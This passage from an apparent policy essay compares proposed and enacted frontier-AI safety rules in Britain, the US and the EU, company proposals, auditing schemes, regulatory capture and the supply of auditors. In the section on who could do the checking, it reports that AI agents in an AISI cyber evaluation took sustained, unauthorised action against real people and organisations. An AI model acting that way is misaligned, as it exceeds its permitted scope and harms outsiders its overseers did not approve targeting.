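The paper treats military AI differently. A contractor would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before the armed forces used its system on a high-risk mission. Engineers would know how the system would be used, so they could apply much of the ordinary hazard analysis.

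### Britain

The United Kingdom has a leading public testing body but no law on frontier AI safety. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices the institute considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry. These practices could become the technical core of a standard, but AISI cannot require companies to adopt them.

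The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this weakness in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British arrangements. The country has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently or see evidence of safety before a release. The government has no power to halt a deployment, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as published model weights.

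The committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. The government would still have to decide what level of risk is tolerable. The committee recommends combining several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Its recommendations do not bind the government, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside Britain's legal reach.

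### What the companies propose

Some AI companies now ask for binding rules. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and be accountable to the government.

Dario Amodei went further in November and outlined legislation in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Neither document has legal force.

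Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) comes closer to the logic of a graded standard because it proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk. Companies would test all their models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most serious risks. Government testing before release would be mandatory for the most advanced models. Microsoft leaves it to governments to write the safety standards.

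OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise supports evaluations by public institutions before release, together with independent assessments. It also calls for harmonised rules on transparency.

Companies and governments thus increasingly agree about who should check. They have said much less about what a developer must prove, as this comparison shows:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the levels | Who decides how much evidence is enough | Outside checker |
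|---|---|---|---|---|
| AALs | Research proposal, with a few audits at AAL-1 | The auditing paper, for audits only | Open | Private auditors, probably with governments at AAL-4 |
| EU Act and Code | In force | Each company, above one legal threshold | Each company, subject to the AI Office | Usually |
| SB 53 | In force | Each company | Each company | Optional |
| RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Each company | Each company | A state office with oversight powers |
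| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Nobody | Each company | An auditor the company hires |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles | NIST | NIST | Independent auditors and the government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Government | Government evaluators |
| Official hazard levels | Unsigned paper | Federal agencies | Open | Federal examiners |
| Commons report | Recommendations | Government | Open | Independent verifiers |
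| Microsoft's plan | Company proposal | Governments | Governments | Third parties, and governments at the frontier |

### Whether it is too early

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate AI too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. An early law might, for example, have entrenched the sixfold safety margin that Anthropic later abandoned. Google DeepMind did not specify security measures for each level in its own framework because it expected them to change substantially, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

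California's law requires companies to report incidents and explain their methods, so that later rules can be based on better evidence. OpenAI similarly favours agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening them with experience.

Aviation partly supports this reply. The first DO-178 had three broad levels, and DO-178B introduced its tables of objectives ten years later, so a rough standard can be a useful start. But aircraft changed slowly enough for the committee to learn from each edition before the next generation of aircraft arrived, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

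A required test for cyber capability may be out of date within a year. Other rules would apply equally well to later models, such as requiring that the checker be financially independent of the developer, or that a company state its risk limit before seeing the test results. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for detailed methods than for rules like these.

### Whether standards bodies are too slow

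Aviation committees have spent years on a single standard. Even the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is long for this industry. If models improve by a factor of nine in a year, as in the earlier example about Anthropic's research threshold, then in 18 months they improve by a factor of

9^1.5 = 27.

A standard could therefore describe models that companies had stopped using by the time it took effect.

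Some public bodies work faster. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a new edition of its AI framework every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on grading AI safety risks. But a framework of principles is much easier to revise than objectives that engineers must demonstrate one by one.

Legislators can also separate emergency powers from detailed standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order a halt almost immediately, and the standards would follow later. Cantwell's framework would have NIST update its standards regularly. These arrangements would deal with the worst cases sooner, but an official deciding on a halt before the standards existed would have to rely mostly on the company's evidence and personal judgement.

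### Whether large companies would capture the rules

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that leading companies will support rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. For example, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company with revenue of $500 million 0.2% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up with revenue of $5 million 20%.

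Thresholds are the usual way to spare small companies the cost of compliance. California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and Brundage and colleagues reserve AAL-2 for developers near the frontier. These thresholds protect most small companies, but they leave the public exposed if a small company builds a very dangerous model. Grading by hazard instead of revenue would handle that case better, though the small company would again bear the cost.

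Large companies could also capture the rules through their expertise. Microsoft advises governments to build on practices industry has already developed, while keeping authority over the requirements themselves. This is probably the quickest way for regulators to start, since developers know the most about their own models. But if officials copied the existing frameworks into law, each company's choices about thresholds and evidence would become legal requirements.

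Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of regulation is costly and confusing. Aviation does benefit from a single national authority. But the California and New York laws are currently similar enough that a company can meet most of the requirements of both with one framework, and a weak federal law that replaced them could reduce companies' duties.

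### Who could do the checking

Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI companies. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer moved to Anthropic, another moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they are also why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods between jobs at AI companies and at their auditors. Six companies have until 31 December to find external auditors, and many of the best candidates have worked with at least one of these companies.

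Testing frontier models can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened its security. A new audit firm with a few weeks to prepare is unlikely to test more safely than AISI, one of the most experienced public testing bodies.

Brundage and colleagues propose to increase the supply of auditors with an accreditation scheme and with teams that combine specialists from several organisations. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This would take time to build, and accrediting people too quickly could produce auditors who mostly fill in checklists.

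Government staff placed inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act and the unsigned paper propose, would have the access they need and would not depend on the company's fees. But the government would have to recruit from the same small pool of qualified people and compete with companies that pay far more. The FAA eased a similar shortage by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its work. An AI regulator could do the same, but its oversight would be somewhat less independent.

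Without a common criterion, auditors would still disagree even if there were more of them. METR and Anthropic, for example, applied Anthropic's threshold for automated research differently, although both had expert staff and extensive data. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but needs an external standard to judge whether the framework is strict enough.
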